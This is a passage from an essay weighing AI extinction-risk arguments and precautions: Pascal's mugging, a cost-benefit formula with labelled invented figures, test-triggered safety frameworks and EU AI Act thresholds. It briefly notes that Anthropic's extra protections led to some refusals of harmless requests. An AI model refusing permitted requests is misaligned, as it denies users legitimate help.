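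The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly cost. Narayanan and Kapoor think some people reason similarly about AI. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because it rules out all future lives, preventing it has to be everyone's top priority, however unlikely extinction is.

One reply to the mugger, suggested by the economist Robin Hanson, is that very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the probability of being one of them should fall as N rises. Another is that opposite threats are just as easy to invent. The stranger might kill everyone only if you *do* pay, just as a ban on AI might doom humanity by preventing the discovery of a cure for some future plague. If there is no more evidence for one story than for its opposite, neither gives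 a reason to act.

Most people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people insure their houses against fires that are about as unlikely in a given year. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has ruled out that the true figure is a million times lower. The disagreement is then about how good the evidence is, which the size of the possible loss can't settle.

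Physicists faced a similar question around 2000, when they considered whether a collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk over ten years was below two in a hundred million, and called this safe. Kent calculated that, with six billion people alive, this limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that a standard consistent with official policy on radiation would require a risk of no more than about one in 10¹⁵ a year.

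But Kent also stressed that two in a hundred million was an upper limit and not an estimate. The observations couldn't exclude a risk up to that size, but the theoretical arguments against any such disaster were much stronger. Likewise, being unable to show that the risk from AI is below 1% doesn't make it 1%. It would also be unreasonable to hold AI developers to Kent's limit, because nobody can prove that a risk is that small without well-understood laws to calculate it from.

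### A cheap precaution and an expensive one

How much evidence a precaution needs depends on what it costs and how much it would help. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L and has a probability p if nobody takes precautions. A precaution that removes a share r of the risk has an expected benefit of p × r × L. If it costs C, it is worth taking when

p > C / (r × L).

This example uses invented figures to show how the comparison works. An AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's economic output. Requiring companies to test their models and report incidents would cost $1 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. Stopping development of the most advanced models for a year would cost $2 trillion and remove half of the risk.

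| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit of testing and reporting (cost: $1 billion) | Expected benefit of a one-year halt (cost: $2 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |

Testing and reporting are justified if the probability is above 0.01%, while the halt is justified only above 4%. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 3% should therefore both accept the tests and reject the halt. At 0.001%, even testing and reporting are not justified, so this method doesn't call for precautions against every imagined disaster.

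The answer also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much of the risk a halt would remove. If the catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad, as it might be if it killed everyone, the halt would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.04%. If a halt only moved the work to less careful companies, it would remove none of the risk and would not be worthwhile at any probability. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that people who estimate the risk seldom specify what precautions would be taken in the meantime. Companies already try to make their systems do what users want, so it is hard to define what the risk would be without precautions, or to know how much a new precaution would reduce it.

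Some precautions are worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives. Luuk recommends limiting what AI agents can reach and what secrets they can read "at any capability level". These limits also protect against thieves and ordinary software faults, so part of their benefit doesn't depend on p.

Gathering evidence can be worth much more than the harm it directly prevents. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the danger is serious, meaning a 10% probability of catastrophe, and otherwise no danger. The overall probability of catastrophe is 1%, so a halt isn't worthwhile. But if tests could reveal which case is true, a government could order a halt only in the serious case, where it would gain $5 trillion and cost $2 trillion. The expected gain from knowing would be a tenth of the $3 trillion difference, or $300 billion. This supports Casper and colleagues' view that the first rules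 should produce information, as long as it arrives in time to be used.

The United States increased its spending on the atomic bomb as evidence grew that one could be built. After Szilard and Einstein's warning, the government first spent $6,000 on materials for experiments. It committed billions only after further research made a bomb look feasible.

### Commitments triggered by tests

A government or company can also decide in advance what it will do if an AI reaches a particular level of ability. This addresses both sceptics' objection to burdensome restrictions based on an imagined scenario and other people's worry about waiting for a disaster. Several leading AI companies have published safety frameworks of this kind since 2023.

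In 2025, Anthropic's framework included a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic promised stronger security and tighter controls on use for any model that reached it. In May that year, it applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. In effect, Anthropic required proof that the model was safe before it would omit the precautions.

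That may have been a false alarm, since the eight-week laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from models of that period. If so, it mostly led to extra security work and some refusals of harmless requests, a much smaller loss than abandoning the model would have been.

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

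Computation is only a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for danger. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with a ninth of the computation, and the presumption wouldn't apply. The law partly allows for this, since regulators can add a smaller model to the list and a developer can argue that a larger one isn't dangerous. Casper and colleagues accept that computation can be a poor guide to risk, but think it may be the only practical one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. For process rules, they consider the harm from a mistake negligible, because it mostly means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

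Testing abilities directly doesn't remove the problem, because test scores can also be a poor guide to what a model does in practice. A threshold based on them could require unnecessary precautions for a harmless model, or miss a dangerous one whose abilities the tests don't cover.

People who expect rapid progress worry more that the trigger will come too late. At METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months, the length of software task that AI can finish would roughly triple between tests held six months apart. If a company then took another six months to put safeguards in place, that length would have grown about tenfold in total. To have safeguards ready in time, the company would have to set its threshold at about a tenth of the task length it considers dangerous. But many harmless models would also cross a threshold that low, which is what sceptics object to.

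Companies that write their own thresholds can raise them when they become inconvenient. Kent saw a similar problem at Brookhaven, where physicists who wanted the experiments to go ahead also judged how much risk was acceptable. He recommended agreeing on the limits well in advance and including experts with no stake in the experiment in the debate.
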